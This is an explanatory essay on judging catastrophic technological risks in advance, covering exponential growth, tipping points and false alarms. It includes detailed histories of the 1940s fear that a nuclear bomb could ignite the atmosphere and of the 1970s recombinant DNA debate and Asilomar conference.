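# Judging catastrophic technological risks in advance: exponential growth, tipping points and false alarms

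## How harm can grow exponentially or cross a threshold

People sometimes have to judge whether a new technology could cause a catastrophe before anyone has used it, or before its effects can appear. This is called an ex ante assessment. With most technologies, society can recover from a wrong assessment. When early aircraft crashed, for example, investigators worked out why and designers changed the next model. The difficult cases are technologies whose harm could multiply, as an infection does, or could push a larger system past a point from which it will not return by itself. Since the 1940s, scientists have raised fears of this kind about the atomic bomb, genetically engineered bacteria, the gases once common in refrigerators and spray cans, microscopic machines that copy themselves, and particle colliders. The most recent fears concern bacteria built from mirror-image molecules and artificial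 intelligence (AI) that speeds up research on AI.

### Reproduction numbers and doubling times

A process multiplies when each unit produces further units, as when an infected person infects others or a bacterium divides. The reproduction number is how many new units each unit produces per cycle. *Complexity of the Basic Reproduction Number (R0)* (Delamater, Street and colleagues, 2019) traces the idea to demography, where researchers used it to count offspring. Epidemiologists adopted it in the 1950s to count infections.

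A process grows if its reproduction number is above 1 and dies out if it is below 1. A process that starts with N units and has reproduction number R will have N × Rⁿ units after n cycles. Starting from 1,000 units, a reproduction number of 1.05 gives about 131,500 units after 100 cycles, and 0.95 gives about 6. An assessor who mistakes one of these values for the other, an error of only 0.1, will predict growth when the process will die out, or the reverse. That is a worse mistake than getting the size of the harm wrong.

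An error of a tenth would be small in this field. For measles, one of the best-studied diseases, Delamater and colleagues cite more than 20 published values of the reproduction number between 5.4 and 18, and a later review with a range from 3.7 to 203.3. Some of the variation is real, because the number depends on how often people meet as well as on the germ. Some comes from the models, since researchers almost never count who infected whom and have to infer the number afterwards. Every estimate for measles is far above 1, so the uncertainty hardly affects the judgment that it can spread. The uncertainty matters a great deal for a process whose number is near 1, and even more for one that nobody has started yet.

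Even when the reproduction number is above 1, an outbreak can die out by chance while there are only a few units. Hartfield and Alizon (2013), in *Introducing the Outbreak Threshold in Epidemiology*, calculate that a disease needs on the order of 1/log(R) infected people before it is likely to avoid dying out this way. This is about 20 people at a reproduction number of 1.05, and one or two at a reproduction number of 2. A few releases that caused no outbreak are therefore weak evidence that the reproduction number is below 1.

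The reproduction number, R, measures how many new cases each case causes, but not how quickly. The doubling time measures speed, as the time an exponentially growing quantity takes to double. It equals the length of a cycle multiplied by log 2 / log R, so a process with an R of 1.05 doubles about every 14 cycles. That is about two weeks if a cycle lasts a day and 14 years if it lasts a year, which gives a government much longer to decide what to do.

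Short doubling times leave very little warning. Suppose a harm stands at 1% of the worst it could ever become and doubles every month. After three months it is at 8%, which many people would still call a minor problem. It reaches the ceiling in under seven months, because 100 is a little less than seven doublings. An institution that takes four months to notice, agree and act will find the harm at 16%, and one that takes six months will find it at 64%. Starting from a tenth of the amount buys only another 3.3 months. Slowing the process so that it doubles every two months buys more, since that doubles the whole period. (In faster-than-exponential growth, which some people expect from AI that speeds up AI research, each doubling takes less time than the last, and even this arithmetic is too generous.)

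Most people judge exponential growth by intuition rather than arithmetic, and they tend to underestimate it, which psychologists call exponential growth bias. On 25 and 26 March 2020, with Swiss schools and shops closed because of COVID-19, Schonger and Sele (2020), in *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases*, tested 459 Swiss university students from outside the sciences and asked them not to use calculators. One version of the problem described a country with 974 cases of a disease, growing by 26% a day, and asked how many cases there would be in 30 days. The answer is about 1 million. The median answer was 15,000, and 90% of the students who saw this version guessed too low. If the country had kept adding 253 cases a day, as it did on the first day, the total would have been about 8,600, so the median answer was much closer to linear growth than to the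 correct figure.

The wording made a large difference. When other students read that cases doubled every three days, which is the same growth rate, the median rose to 256,000. When Schonger and Sele asked how long the country had until it reached a million cases, the median answer was 30 days, which is correct. People made the same error with real cases as with hypothetical ones. In *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing*, Lammers, Crusius and Gast (2020) asked Americans that same month to estimate the case counts of the previous five days. Participants underestimated the growth by 45.7% on average, and a three-sentence reminder reduced the error. Professional risk assessors can calculate the growth, so the bias matters more for whether voters and ministers believe them.

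### Exponential or logistic growth

Nothing grows exponentially for ever. An epidemic runs out of people to infect, and a new product runs out of buyers. The usual model of a process with a ceiling is logistic growth, which looks exponential at first and levels off as it nears the ceiling. Its equation is

dy/dt = k · y · (1 − y/L)

where y is the current size, k the initial growth rate and L the ceiling. The term in brackets is the brake. When y is 1% of the ceiling, the brake takes 1% off the growth rate; at 10% it takes off a tenth. Growth is fastest at half the ceiling, the inflection point, and slows from there.

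Early data show little sign of the limits that will eventually slow growth, which makes it hard to judge a danger early. In *Sigmoids behaving badly* (a sigmoid is an S-shaped curve), Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021) show that early measurements determine the growth rate well but the ceiling barely at all. After the inflection point, the reverse is true. Better instruments don't necessarily help. The paper constructs a family of curves that grow exactly exponentially until they reach half their ceiling and only then slow. Until a curve with a low ceiling reaches that halfway level, even an infinite number of perfect measurements could not distinguish it from a curve with a ceiling ten times higher.

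People still fit S-curves to early data, and the fits tend to put the inflection point too close to the present and the ceiling too low, at around twice the current level. The effect on a risk assessment depends on what is growing. Sandberg and colleagues give the example of oil. In 1956 the geophysicist M. King Hubbert predicted that world production would peak between 1985 and 2000. Forecasters have announced an imminent peak ever since, causing repeated alarm about scarcity while production kept rising. With COVID-19, the same bias produced false comfort. Peipei Wang and colleagues forecast in July 2020 that cases would peak that October and total 14.12 million worldwide, but by September 2021 the count was at least ten times that.

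The problem has come up again with AI. METR, a research non-profit, measures the length of software task, in human working time, that an AI system can complete with a 50% success rate. It found that this length had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted an S-curve to METR's figures up to November 2025 and got an inflection point of 6 June 2025. They also proved that several S-curves multiplied together, each taking off as the one before it flattens, can look like one long exponential until the last of them levels off. They added that the data alone could not rule out either an exponential or an S-curve. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* rejects the logistic (S-curve) fit, on the grounds that growth has shown no sign of slowing and that small differences in early data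 produce very different ceilings.

Later measurements favour METR so far. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reworked the figures up to May 2026 and criticised how METR estimates them, but did not dispute the exponential trend. The turning point that Ge and colleagues found lay less than six months before their last data point, about where the known bias would produce one. There is still a ceiling, but the curve does not show where it is.

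Knowing what a process needs in order to grow, and how much of it there is, improves a forecast more than another month of data does. A disease, for example, cannot infect more people than there are. In the simplest model, growth stops once a fraction 1 − 1/R of the population has caught it, which is half the population when R is 2.

### Tipping points and hysteresis

Other feared harms can become serious without first growing visibly. According to *Measures of Tipping Points, Robustness, and Path Dependence* (2008), the political scientist Morton Grodzins coined the term "tipping point" in 1957 for the share of non-white residents at which white families began to leave an American neighbourhood. Scientists now use the term more broadly for a threshold past which a system's own feedback moves it to a different state. *Global Tipping Points* (2023), an international scientific assessment,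 describes the change as often abrupt and often irreversible, but its definition requires neither. Someone who warns of a tipping point may be claiming only that feedback would drive the change, only that it would be abrupt, or only that it would be irreversible.

Global Tipping Points' *Key concepts* (2023) uses a chair to show how the feedback works. If you tip the chair back slightly, its weight brings it upright again, but past the balance point the same weight pulls it to the floor without any further push. If you instead hang bags one at a time on the back of an empty chair, it stays upright at first, though each one makes it easier to knock over. Eventually one more bag makes the chair fall, and removing that bag does not raise it.

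The fallen chair illustrates hysteresis, in which a change reverses only when its cause has gone well back past the original threshold. Ecologists often see this. *Rethinking tipping points in spatial ecosystems* (2023) describes ecosystems that collapse under stress and stay collapsed when the stress returns to its old level. If a lake turned murky when pollution reached 10 units and cleared only when it fell to 4, the lake could be clear or murky at 7 units, depending on its history. A regulator who brought pollution back to 9 would see no improvement and might conclude that the theory was wrong.

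Describing a threshold as a single point is a simplification. *Regime shifts and transformations in social-ecological systems* (2025) recommends thinking of tipping lines, since real systems face several stresses at once and the safe level of one depends on the others. In *Tipping points in complex ecological systems*, Hastings, Petrovskii and colleagues (2026) use "tipping point" for several mathematically distinct mechanisms. A sudden shock can also tip a system well before slow stress would. For these reasons, a forecast of where a threshold lies deserves less trust than a forecast that one exists. Researchers have still looked for warning signals before tipping, most prominently in the Atlantic Ocean's overturning circulation.

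Multiplying harm and threshold harm need to be monitored differently. A multiplying harm is visible from the start as a small number growing at a steady rate. Bringing its reproduction number below 1 will reverse it at any size, though this takes more effort as the harm grows. With a threshold harm, the cause can build up for decades with little visible effect, and once the threshold is crossed, removing the cause may no longer be enough to reverse the harm.

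The same process can both grow exponentially and have a threshold. For a disease, the threshold is a reproduction number of 1. If people in a growing city meet a tenth more often, that number can go from 0.95 to 1.05, and outbreaks that used to fizzle out become an epidemic. Changes also often multiply in a system that has passed a tipping point. The Amazon forest gives off moisture that falls as rain and keeps the forest alive, so losing trees reduces the rain, which kills more trees. Global Tipping Points reports that only a small subset of such amplifying loops are strong enough to keep a change going unaided. If each lost tree leads to the loss of only half a tree more, the losses will peter out, as an epidemic does when its reproduction number is below 1. Justifying alarm therefore requires showing that a feedback is strong enough to sustain the change, as well as that it exists.

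### Learning from mistakes, and the record of failed predictions

These mechanisms support an argument for acting before the evidence is complete. The philosopher Nick Bostrom made it in *Existential Risks* (2002) about disasters that would end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. Societies learned to handle fires, epidemics and reactor accidents by suffering them and improving afterwards. Humanity cannot learn that way from a disaster it does not survive, so it has to rely on foresight and accept the burden of precautions against something that has never happened. A weaker form of the argument applies to lesser catastrophes. Societies cannot rely on trial and error when harm multiplies too fast for them to respond after the first signs, or when hysteresis prevents them from reversing it.

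Many predicted catastrophes, however, have proved minor. *A history of failed predictions of doom* (2012), by the science writer Matt Ridley, reviews fifty years of such predictions, including tipping points "that cannot be untipped". The biologist Paul Ehrlich wrote in 1968 that hundreds of millions would starve in the 1970s, but food production per head rose. One study estimated that the human form of mad cow disease could kill as many as 136,000 people in Britain; by 2012 it had killed 176. The World Health Organization forecast 2 million to 7.4 million deaths from bird flu, and about 200 people had died by late 2007. Ridley argues that such forecasts fail because they extend the harmful trend and leave out the response to it, above all innovation. Precautions can also cause harm. In 1976 the United States vaccinated more than 40 million people against a swine flu epidemic that never came,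 and by Ridley's account the vaccine probably killed more people than the flu did.

The record is a good reason to start out sceptical of any new prophecy, but not to dismiss it without examining it. The same article, published eight years before COVID-19, asserted that a new global pandemic was becoming less likely. Its list also mixes false alarms with prevented catastrophes. A false alarm is a warning of harm that would not have happened even without preventive action, while a prevented catastrophe is a predicted harm that did not happen because people acted on the warning. The forecast looks foolish afterwards in both cases, and only a close study of the case can tell them apart. The website If Anyone Builds It accompanies a book that warns of human extinction from AI. Its page *Aren't people always panicking and overreacting to things?* concedes that people often panic over nothing,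 and also concludes that one has to look at the details each time.

The opposite of a false alarm is a missed warning, where the danger was real and people did not act. With the same evidence, people who act on weaker signs will raise more false alarms but miss fewer dangers. Better evidence would reduce both errors, but it tends to come late. The British scholar David Collingridge described this difficulty, now called Collingridge's dilemma, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is young it is easy to change, but nobody knows enough about its harms to justify changing it. By the time the harms are plain, industries and habits have grown up around it, and change is slow and expensive. *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) recounts his example of the motor car, which would have been easy to redesign in 1908, when no one could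 foresee smog or leaded petrol.

Collingridge advised giving up on prediction and preferring decisions that are easy to correct, where a mistake comes to light quickly and costs little to fix. Croy objects that this advice still relies on prediction. Flexibility costs money, and someone who cannot foresee smog cannot judge how much is worth spending on the ability to deal with it. The objection is fair, and it also applies to harms that multiply or cross a threshold. These are the clearest examples of mistakes that are hard to correct, but recognising that a technology could cause one already involves predicting something about that technology.

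That kind of prediction is often possible. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article on forty years of environmental and safety regulation, finds the dilemma much less serious than Collingridge feared, particularly where a new technology does harm through a familiar mechanism. For example, the fumes from a new factory process may follow ordinary chemistry even if the process's commercial effects surprise everyone. Newly discovered mechanisms have been harder to manage, and so have risks that depend on how people respond to an invention. Even in most of the successes, the damage grew before the rules caught up, as happened with car exhaust. The article counts this as success only if nature does not collapse suddenly or irreversibly in the meantime.

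## The fear that an atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere

In July 1942 a small group of physicists met at Berkeley, California, to work out how to build an atomic bomb. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who soon became head of the Los Alamos laboratory, led the discussions. *The earliest DT nuclear fusion discoveries* (2023) lists Hans Bethe, Edward Teller and Emil Konopinski among those present. An atomic bomb gets its energy from fission, the splitting of heavy nuclei such as uranium. Teller was also interested in fusion, in which light nuclei join and release energy, as they do in the sun. Nuclei are positively charged and repel one another, so fusion requires enormous heat, which a fission bomb would supply.

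Teller asked what the heat of an atomic bomb would do to the air, which is mostly nitrogen. If nitrogen nuclei near the bomb fused, the energy they released might heat the surrounding nitrogen until it fused too, and the reaction could spread through the whole atmosphere. As with an epidemic, there was a threshold for spreading. The reaction would die out unless the burning air gained energy faster than it lost it.

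Bethe described what followed in a 1991 interview, which the science journalist John Horgan published as *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*. Oppenheimer called igniting the atmosphere "a terrible possibility" and went to tell Arthur Compton, who directed the project's Chicago laboratory. Bethe meanwhile calculated whether two nitrogen nuclei could get close enough to react, and found it "just incredibly unlikely". In Bethe's telling, this soon convinced Teller and Oppenheimer. But Compton recalled in his memoirs that he and Oppenheimer had thought more experiments were needed to confirm that the air would not ignite, according to *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024).

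The physicists had only some of those experiments by the time of the first test, called Trinity, in July 1945. Wiescher, in *The Manhattan Project and the Development of Nuclear Astrophysics*, describes secret accelerator work at the University of Notre Dame on how electrons and radiation carry energy away from hot matter. Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse. The physicists therefore had better evidence about how the air would cool than about how it would burn. Bethe said in 1991 that the answer had nonetheless been "absolutely clear" before the test. Teller was a little less sure. In October 1945 he wrote to the physicist Enrico Fermi that the risk had been greater at Trinity than it would be with a hydrogen bomb, because the earlier conclusions had rested on longer extrapolations from known facts. (He was arguing for the hydrogen bomb at the time, so the contrast suited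 him.)

Just before the test, Fermi jokingly took bets on whether the atmosphere would catch fire. James Conant, the president of Harvard and a senior administrator of the project, had heard a joke about it a few minutes before the explosion. The flash was so much longer and brighter than he expected that for a moment he thought the atmosphere had caught fire.

### The 1946 calculation

Konopinski, Teller and Cloyd Marvin set out the full argument in *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs*, a secret Los Alamos report (LA-602). It is dated 14 August 1946, thirteen months after Trinity and three weeks after the first underwater nuclear test, and does not record the reasoning before Trinity. That reasoning was probably similar, since Konopinski and Teller had apparently written an earlier, unpublished report in 1943.

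The report is a bounding argument, a calculation showing that disaster does not follow even when every assumption favours it. Its explicit policy was to exaggerate the danger wherever the physics was uncertain.

"Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs" starts with the most dangerous reaction, which is between two nitrogen nuclei. Oxygen and argon nuclei are more stable and would yield little energy. Two nitrogen nuclei can react in several ways, and one of the most energetic produces magnesium and helium nuclei and releases 17.7 MeV. The paper assumes that every reaction releases this much energy. (An MeV, or million electronvolts, is a unit of energy used for single particles. Physicists also use it for temperature, where 1 MeV is about 11.6 billion degrees.)

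Next they needed the reaction's cross-section, the effective target area that one nucleus presents to another, which determines how often collisions lead to fusion. They had no measurements of it, so they assumed that nuclei fuse whenever they touch and used the nuclei's full geometric size, 2 barns (a barn is 10⁻²⁴ square centimetres). In one version of the calculation they kept the figure at 2 barns for all energies, as if the nuclei did not repel each other. In the other they reduced it at low energies, using George Gamow's formula for the chance that a nucleus gets through the electrical barrier. They also considered hydrogen, in case a bomb raised clouds of steam from the sea, and further reactions set off by the fragments of the first. Measured cross-sections for neutrons and helium nuclei striking nitrogen peaked at about an eighth of a barn, so the 2 barns already included a generous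 allowance for these further reactions.

The third step was to calculate how fast the air would lose energy. Hot nuclei pass energy to electrons, and the electrons emit X-rays as they swerve past nuclei. Air is transparent to these X-rays, so their energy escapes. The authors again made an assumption that favoured ignition, namely that the energy released heats the nuclei first and only then the electrons. This keeps the nuclei hot enough to react, while the cooler electrons radiate less.

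They then compared the two rates at each temperature:

safety factor = energy lost per second / energy produced per second

Air could ignite only if its safety factor, the ratio of the energy it radiated to the energy it gained from burning, fell below 1. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller found that the factor stayed above 1 at every temperature but fell as the air got hotter, to only about 1.6 just beyond 10 MeV, a figure they called "disquieting". Air at that temperature would regain about 0.6 units of energy for every unit it radiated, so the burning would die out.

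A temperature of 10 MeV is over 100 billion degrees, and the next question was whether a bomb could produce it. The hot region would have to be large, because the fragments would escape from a small one before heating the air around them. According to the paper, heating a sphere of air 57 metres in radius would require the complete fission of about 1.5 million kilograms of material, even if all the energy went into the air. In practice, only a small fraction would. The Trinity bomb fissioned about one kilogram. The energy required is roughly 29,000 megatons (millions of tons of TNT), more than 500 times the yield of the largest bomb ever exploded, which the Soviet Union tested in 1961.

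Even with a bomb of that size, X-rays leaving the large fireball would collide with hot electrons and take more energy from them, an effect known as inverse Compton scattering. The paper estimates that this would become important once the burning had spread about 100 metres, a short distance compared with the depth of the atmosphere. Its abstract concludes that the scattering would make a chain reaction in air "impossible".

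The authors were more cautious on the last page, where they wrote that some "less simple mode of burning" might still sustain itself. Even a reaction that stopped within a few hundred metres, they added, might cause a worldwide catastrophe through the shock to the earth and radioactive contamination. They concluded that it was "unreasonable to expect" the nitrogen reaction to spread, but thought further work "highly desirable" because their argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis.

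### What the argument covers

Konopinski, Marvin and Teller used a bounding argument, so they did not need to know the true cross-section or estimate how likely different values were. Any value up to 2 barns led to the same conclusion. The experiments they asked for came in the 1950s, when Oak Ridge National Laboratory built an accelerator that could be used to measure the fusion of nitrogen nuclei. Alexander Zucker, who worked on it, later said that nobody had told the experimenters directly why the data mattered. Wiescher and Langanke report that fusion turned out to be less likely than the geometric size of the nuclei implied, so the assumed cross-section had been pessimistic, as intended.

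Bethe had already made a separate public argument in *Can Air or Water Be Exploded?* (Bethe, 1946). A bomb of the existing design heats the surrounding air or water to about a million degrees, while he put the centre of an ordinary star at about 20 million. The elements common in air and water are also common in stars, where even the fastest reactions take millions of years to use up their fuel. A star stays hot because its radiation escapes very slowly, whereas a small fireball loses its heat almost at once. He calculated that even at 20 million degrees, water would lose energy at least 10²⁶ times faster than it produced it. He treated the comparison with stars only as supporting evidence, because astronomers' figures for temperatures inside stars were theoretical. He also wanted a new calculation before any test of an improved bomb.

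A bounding argument is limited to the mechanisms its authors thought of. Percy Bridgman, a Nobel Prize-winning physicist, made this point to Bethe in March 1946, before the first underwater test. Bridgman admitted to knowing little nuclear physics, but wrote that even the best mind lacks the imagination to foresee what will happen far into new territory. Wiescher and Langanke note that LA-602 did not consider neutrons from the bomb turning atmospheric nitrogen into radioactive carbon-14. This reaction posed no danger of ignition, but by the 1960s bomb tests had doubled the proportion of carbon-14 in the air.

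An omission had more serious consequences on 1 March 1954, when the United States exploded Castle Bravo, its first deliverable hydrogen bomb, at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. The designers expected 6 megatons and got 15, according to a caption in a 2025 reprint of Bethe's *The Hydrogen Bomb* (1950). They knew that the lithium-6 in the fuel would produce tritium, a form of hydrogen that fuses easily, but they had treated the rest of the lithium, lithium-7, as practically inert. The bomb's fast neutrons made the lithium-7 produce tritium too, which added to the explosion. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the boat's crew died.

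The Bravo designers were making a best estimate of the yield, without the deliberately pessimistic assumptions of a bounding argument. Their mistake still shows how much one neglected reaction can matter, even when experts are analysing their own bomb. A similar 2.5-fold error in the energy produced would have exceeded the safety factor of 1.6 at 10 MeV. It would have made no practical difference at a million degrees, where the margin was enormous. The case for safety therefore depended heavily on no bomb being able to heat the air to anywhere near 10 MeV. It also depended on the reasoning being correct, and no safety factor measures the possibility that it was not (argument failure).

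### The "three in a million" threshold

In 1959 the novelist Pearl Buck published an interview with Compton in *The American Weekly*. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes the passage that made the interview famous. Buck wrote that Compton would not have gone ahead if the chance of vaporising the earth had proved greater than about three in one million, and that "Calculation proved the figures slightly less". In the same interview Compton said it would have been better to accept Nazi slavery than "to run the chance" of ending humanity, which sounds like a refusal to accept any risk.

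The source of the number is unclear. Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, notes that LA-602 contains no probability of catastrophe and no result from which anyone could derive one. Bethe gave several explanations over the years. In 1976 he wrote that Buck had "completely misunderstood" Compton. In 1991 he told Horgan that Compton had never seen the calculations and had kept worrying. When Kent asked him in 2000, he replied through a colleague that Compton had made the figure up "off the top of his head" and that it was "far, far too large".

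Kent thinks the article probably quoted Compton correctly. A misquoted scientist would have wanted to deny gambling with humanity's future, and Kent knew of no attempt by Compton to correct the article. This argument is reasonable but not conclusive, since Compton died three years after the article appeared. If the quotation is accurate, it shows how much risk Compton would have accepted, not how much there was. In 1945, when about 2.3 billion people were alive, a three-in-a-million chance of killing everyone meant nearly 7,000 expected deaths, before counting any future generations. Kent remarks that the article seems to have caused no controversy.

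### Dudley's challenge and the later calculations

Horace Dudley, a professor of radiation physics in Illinois, revived the figure in November 1975 in "The Ultimate Catastrophe", an article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. Dudley warned that a nuclear explosion might still ignite the air or the oceans, and wanted someone to repeat the calculations on a modern computer. Bethe replied in the same journal: "Ignition is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible." He had been more guarded soon after the war, when *Time* quoted him telling a Senate committee that ignition "seems extremely unlikely". By 1976 the stronger claim had better evidence behind it, including measured cross-sections and hydrogen bomb explosions that had not ignited the air or the oceans.

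Dudley got his computer calculation in a government letter. In Batzel (1975), *LLL Comments on the Ultimate Catastrophe*, the director of the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory described new simulations with even more pessimistic assumptions than those of 1946. In the simulations, the cross-section for nitrogen fusion at high energies was five times the geometric size of the nucleus, and the bomb released 375 megatons in a small fraction of a microsecond. The reactions in the air stopped after adding less than 2.5% to the bomb's energy.

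The Livermore team also tested a kind of mechanism that Konopinski, Marvin and Teller had left open. The physicist J. R. McNally had suggested that particles from one reaction might trigger the next directly, so the air would not have to stay hot. Batzel reported that the measured cross-sections were more than ten times too small to sustain such a chain, and that other reactions would absorb the particles. For the sea, the team assumed over 100 times the real concentration of deuterium, the heavy form of hydrogen that is the easiest part of water to fuse. Even then, the later burning of deuterium added only 0.006% to the energy of a 500-megaton explosion. The burning also failed to spread in a simulated sea of pure heavy water.

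Two Livermore physicists, Weaver and Wood (1979), later asked what a self-sustaining nuclear detonation would require. In *Necessary conditions for the initiation and propagation of nuclear-detonation waves*, they concluded that neither the earth's atmosphere nor its oceans could sustain one "under any circumstances". An ocean with twenty times as much deuterium as the real one could burn, but igniting it would take an explosion of 20 million megatons, about 400,000 times the Soviet test of 1961.

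## Recombinant DNA and the Asilomar conference

Physicists could use a calculation to assess the risk of igniting the air. Thirty years later, molecular biologists feared that they might accidentally create a harmful organism, but they knew too little about how bacteria live outside the laboratory to calculate the risk. They could find out how dangerous their research was only by doing experiments.

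Recombinant DNA combines genetic material from different organisms. Certain enzymes cut DNA at particular points and leave "sticky" ends, which join to any DNA cut with the same enzyme. Biologists can therefore insert a toad gene, for example, into a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that bacteria copy as they multiply. One bacterium with this plasmid grows overnight into billions, each carrying the toad gene. In 1973 Stanley Cohen of Stanford University and Herbert Boyer of the University of California, San Francisco, joined two plasmids that carried resistance to different antibiotics and put the result into the bacterium *Escherichia coli* (E. coli). By the next summer biologists had also spliced toad and fruit fly DNA into plasmids.

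### The fear of a bacterium that spreads

E. coli lives in the human gut and exchanges genes with other bacteria, some of which cause disease. For an accident to become a catastrophe, an altered bacterium had to escape, perhaps inside a laboratory worker. The bacterium or its plasmid then had to multiply outside, and the new gene had to do damage, for instance by producing a toxin, defeating an antibiotic or causing cancer. The bacterium and the plasmid had separate reproduction numbers, because a laboratory strain that died out in the gut might first pass its plasmid to hardier bacteria, which would go on copying it. *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will* (Cobb, 2025) quotes the Cambridge biologist Sydney Brenner's warning that accidents in this field, unlike car accidents, "are self-replicating and could also be contagious".

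The worry began with one experiment. In 1971 Paul Berg of Stanford was preparing to combine bacterial genes with DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, and one option was to put the hybrid into E. coli. Robert Pollack, a microbiologist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, telephoned to object. Berg consulted colleagues and postponed that part of the work, according to Fredrickson (1991), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*. (Donald Fredrickson directed the National Institutes of Health, or NIH, the main American funder of medical research, during most of the controversy.)

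Some evidence about SV40 was already reassuring. The virus had contaminated early batches of polio vaccine, and when about 100 scientists reviewed the risks of tumour viruses in January 1973, the available data on several million recipients showed no change in cancer rates. But these data didn't help much in judging the risk from a gut bacterium carrying the virus's genes.

### The pause of 1974

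In June 1973 Boyer described the new splicing method at a conference in New Hampshire. Participants voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to study the hazards, and the Academy turned to Berg. In *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1974), published in *Science* that July, his committee asked scientists everywhere to defer two types of experiment. One would give bacteria antibiotic resistance or toxin genes that they did not already have. The other would link DNA from animal viruses, including tumour viruses, to plasmids or other DNA that copies itself. The committee asked researchers only to "carefully weigh" plans to insert ordinary animal DNA.

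Berg's committee acknowledged that its concern rested on "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that a pause would delay or perhaps prevent worthwhile research. It also asked NIH to set up an advisory committee and called for an international meeting early in 1975. Scientists universally observed the pause, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. Time's *Doomsday* describes it as their first such attempt since 1939, when a few physicists asked colleagues to stop publishing atomic data that Germany might use.

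### Matching containment to risk

About 150 scientists met from 24 to 27 February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. They disagreed sharply about how much caution the evidence justified. James Watson, the co-discoverer of DNA's structure, had signed the 1974 letter but now wanted to end the pause without imposing categorical restrictions. Ephraim Anderson, a British expert on gut infections, asked the panel that had proposed strict rules for plasmids how many of them had handled organisms capable of causing epidemics. The members sheepishly admitted that they had too little experience.

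Anderson and a colleague, William Smith, also presented experimental evidence that K-12, the standard laboratory strain of E. coli, was unlikely to pass plasmids to other gut bacteria. The plasmid panel had calculated how unlikely K-12 was to become dangerous. According to Fredrickson, the debate moved too fast for anyone to reflect on these calculations, so some of the evidence that later justified looser rules had little effect at the meeting.

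Brenner argued for biological containment, which meant using bacteria and plasmids too weak to survive outside the laboratory. This weakness would still offer protection if someone made a mistake and the bacteria escaped from a sealed room. One group of scientists worked late that night and by morning had sketched a safer virus for carrying genes into bacteria.

On the last morning the participants approved a provisional statement, with only four or five hands raised against it, among them Watson's and Cohen's. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975), in *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, set out its main principle, that the effectiveness of containment should match the estimated risk as closely as possible. They defined four levels:

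| Risk | Type of experiment | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Hazards can be assessed accurately and should be minimal | Laboratory coats, no eating or drinking, prompt disinfection |
| Low | New types of organism, but available information suggests no appreciable change in their ecology, no significant increase in their power to cause disease, and no loss of effective treatment | Restricted access, no pipetting by mouth, safety cabinets for work that creates sprays |
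| Moderate | Could produce an agent with significant potential for disease or ecological disruption | Gloves, air pressure kept below that outside, weakened bacteria and gene carriers |
| High | Could produce severe ecological disruption or disease | Air locks, showers on leaving, treated air and waste, rigorously tested weakened organisms |

Some experiments were to be postponed, including those using DNA from highly dangerous pathogens or genes for toxins. Berg and colleagues called the risk estimates intuitive and the classifications interim. They expected to start with strict standards and then tighten or relax them, and they listed what biologists most needed to find out, beginning with how well laboratory bacteria survive outside the lab.

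NIH turned these principles into detailed guidelines, which Fredrickson released on 23 June 1976. NIH (1976) acknowledged that the guidelines were stricter than the Asilomar recommendations. The guidelines graded laboratories from P1, which meant ordinary good practice, to P4, the kind used for the most dangerous known pathogens. A separate scale graded the bacteria, starting with EK1 for standard K-12. EK2 meant a strain altered so that only about one bacterium in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory, and EK3 required researchers to confirm this by feeding the bacteria to animals.

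A litre of dense culture holds roughly a trillion bacteria, so at a survival rate of one in 100 million, about 10,000 could survive a spill. Safety therefore also depended on the survivors not multiplying or passing on their plasmids.

The guidelines were not law. At first they applied only to researchers with NIH funding, as the Congressional Research Service (1982) explains, though other federal agencies later required their own grant holders to comply. Between 1976 and 1979, members of Congress introduced at least twelve bills to regulate the research, but Congress passed none of them.

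### Testing the worst case

Weakened bacteria and sealed laboratories reduced the danger, but scientists still didn't know how large it had been. Fredrickson points out that the experiments that could provide the answer were the ones scientists had ruled out as potentially hazardous. Wallace Rowe, Malcolm Martin and colleagues at NIH found a way to do such an experiment with little risk to people and published the main results in *Science* in March 1979.

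They used polyoma, a virus that causes tumours in rodents but is not known to infect humans. Tiny doses infect mice, which then produce antibodies that a blood test can detect, so polyoma was a good test of whether a gut bacterium carrying a tumour virus's genes could infect an animal. In a P4 laboratory, the team inserted the virus's complete genome into plasmids and into phages (viruses that infect bacteria) and grew them in K-12. They then fed the living bacteria to mice or injected them, and separately tested the phages and the purified DNA.

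Bacteria carrying one copy of the polyoma genome infected none of the mice. The purified plasmid DNA did not infect them either, until the researchers cut the viral part free. The infections that followed showed that the bacteria had been carrying a working viral genome and that the test could detect one. But when the team joined two copies of the genome end to end, so that a mouse cell could recover an intact one, injected phages and DNA did cause some infections, though far less readily than the virus itself.

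Splicing a dangerous virus into E. coli therefore made it much less dangerous, at least for this virus in mice. The experiment did not test bacteria carrying genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance, which could do harm without releasing a virus.

Specialists who met at Falmouth, Massachusetts, in 1977 concluded that inserting foreign DNA into E. coli K-12 posed no serious risk of turning it into an epidemic strain. K-12 has spent decades in laboratories and competes poorly in the gut. Roy Curtiss, an American microbiologist, had sent colleagues a 16-page memorandum in 1974 urging even tighter limits than Berg's. He then spent years building and testing a weakened strain, and in 1977 he wrote to Fredrickson that he no longer thought inserting foreign DNA into K-12 endangered the public.

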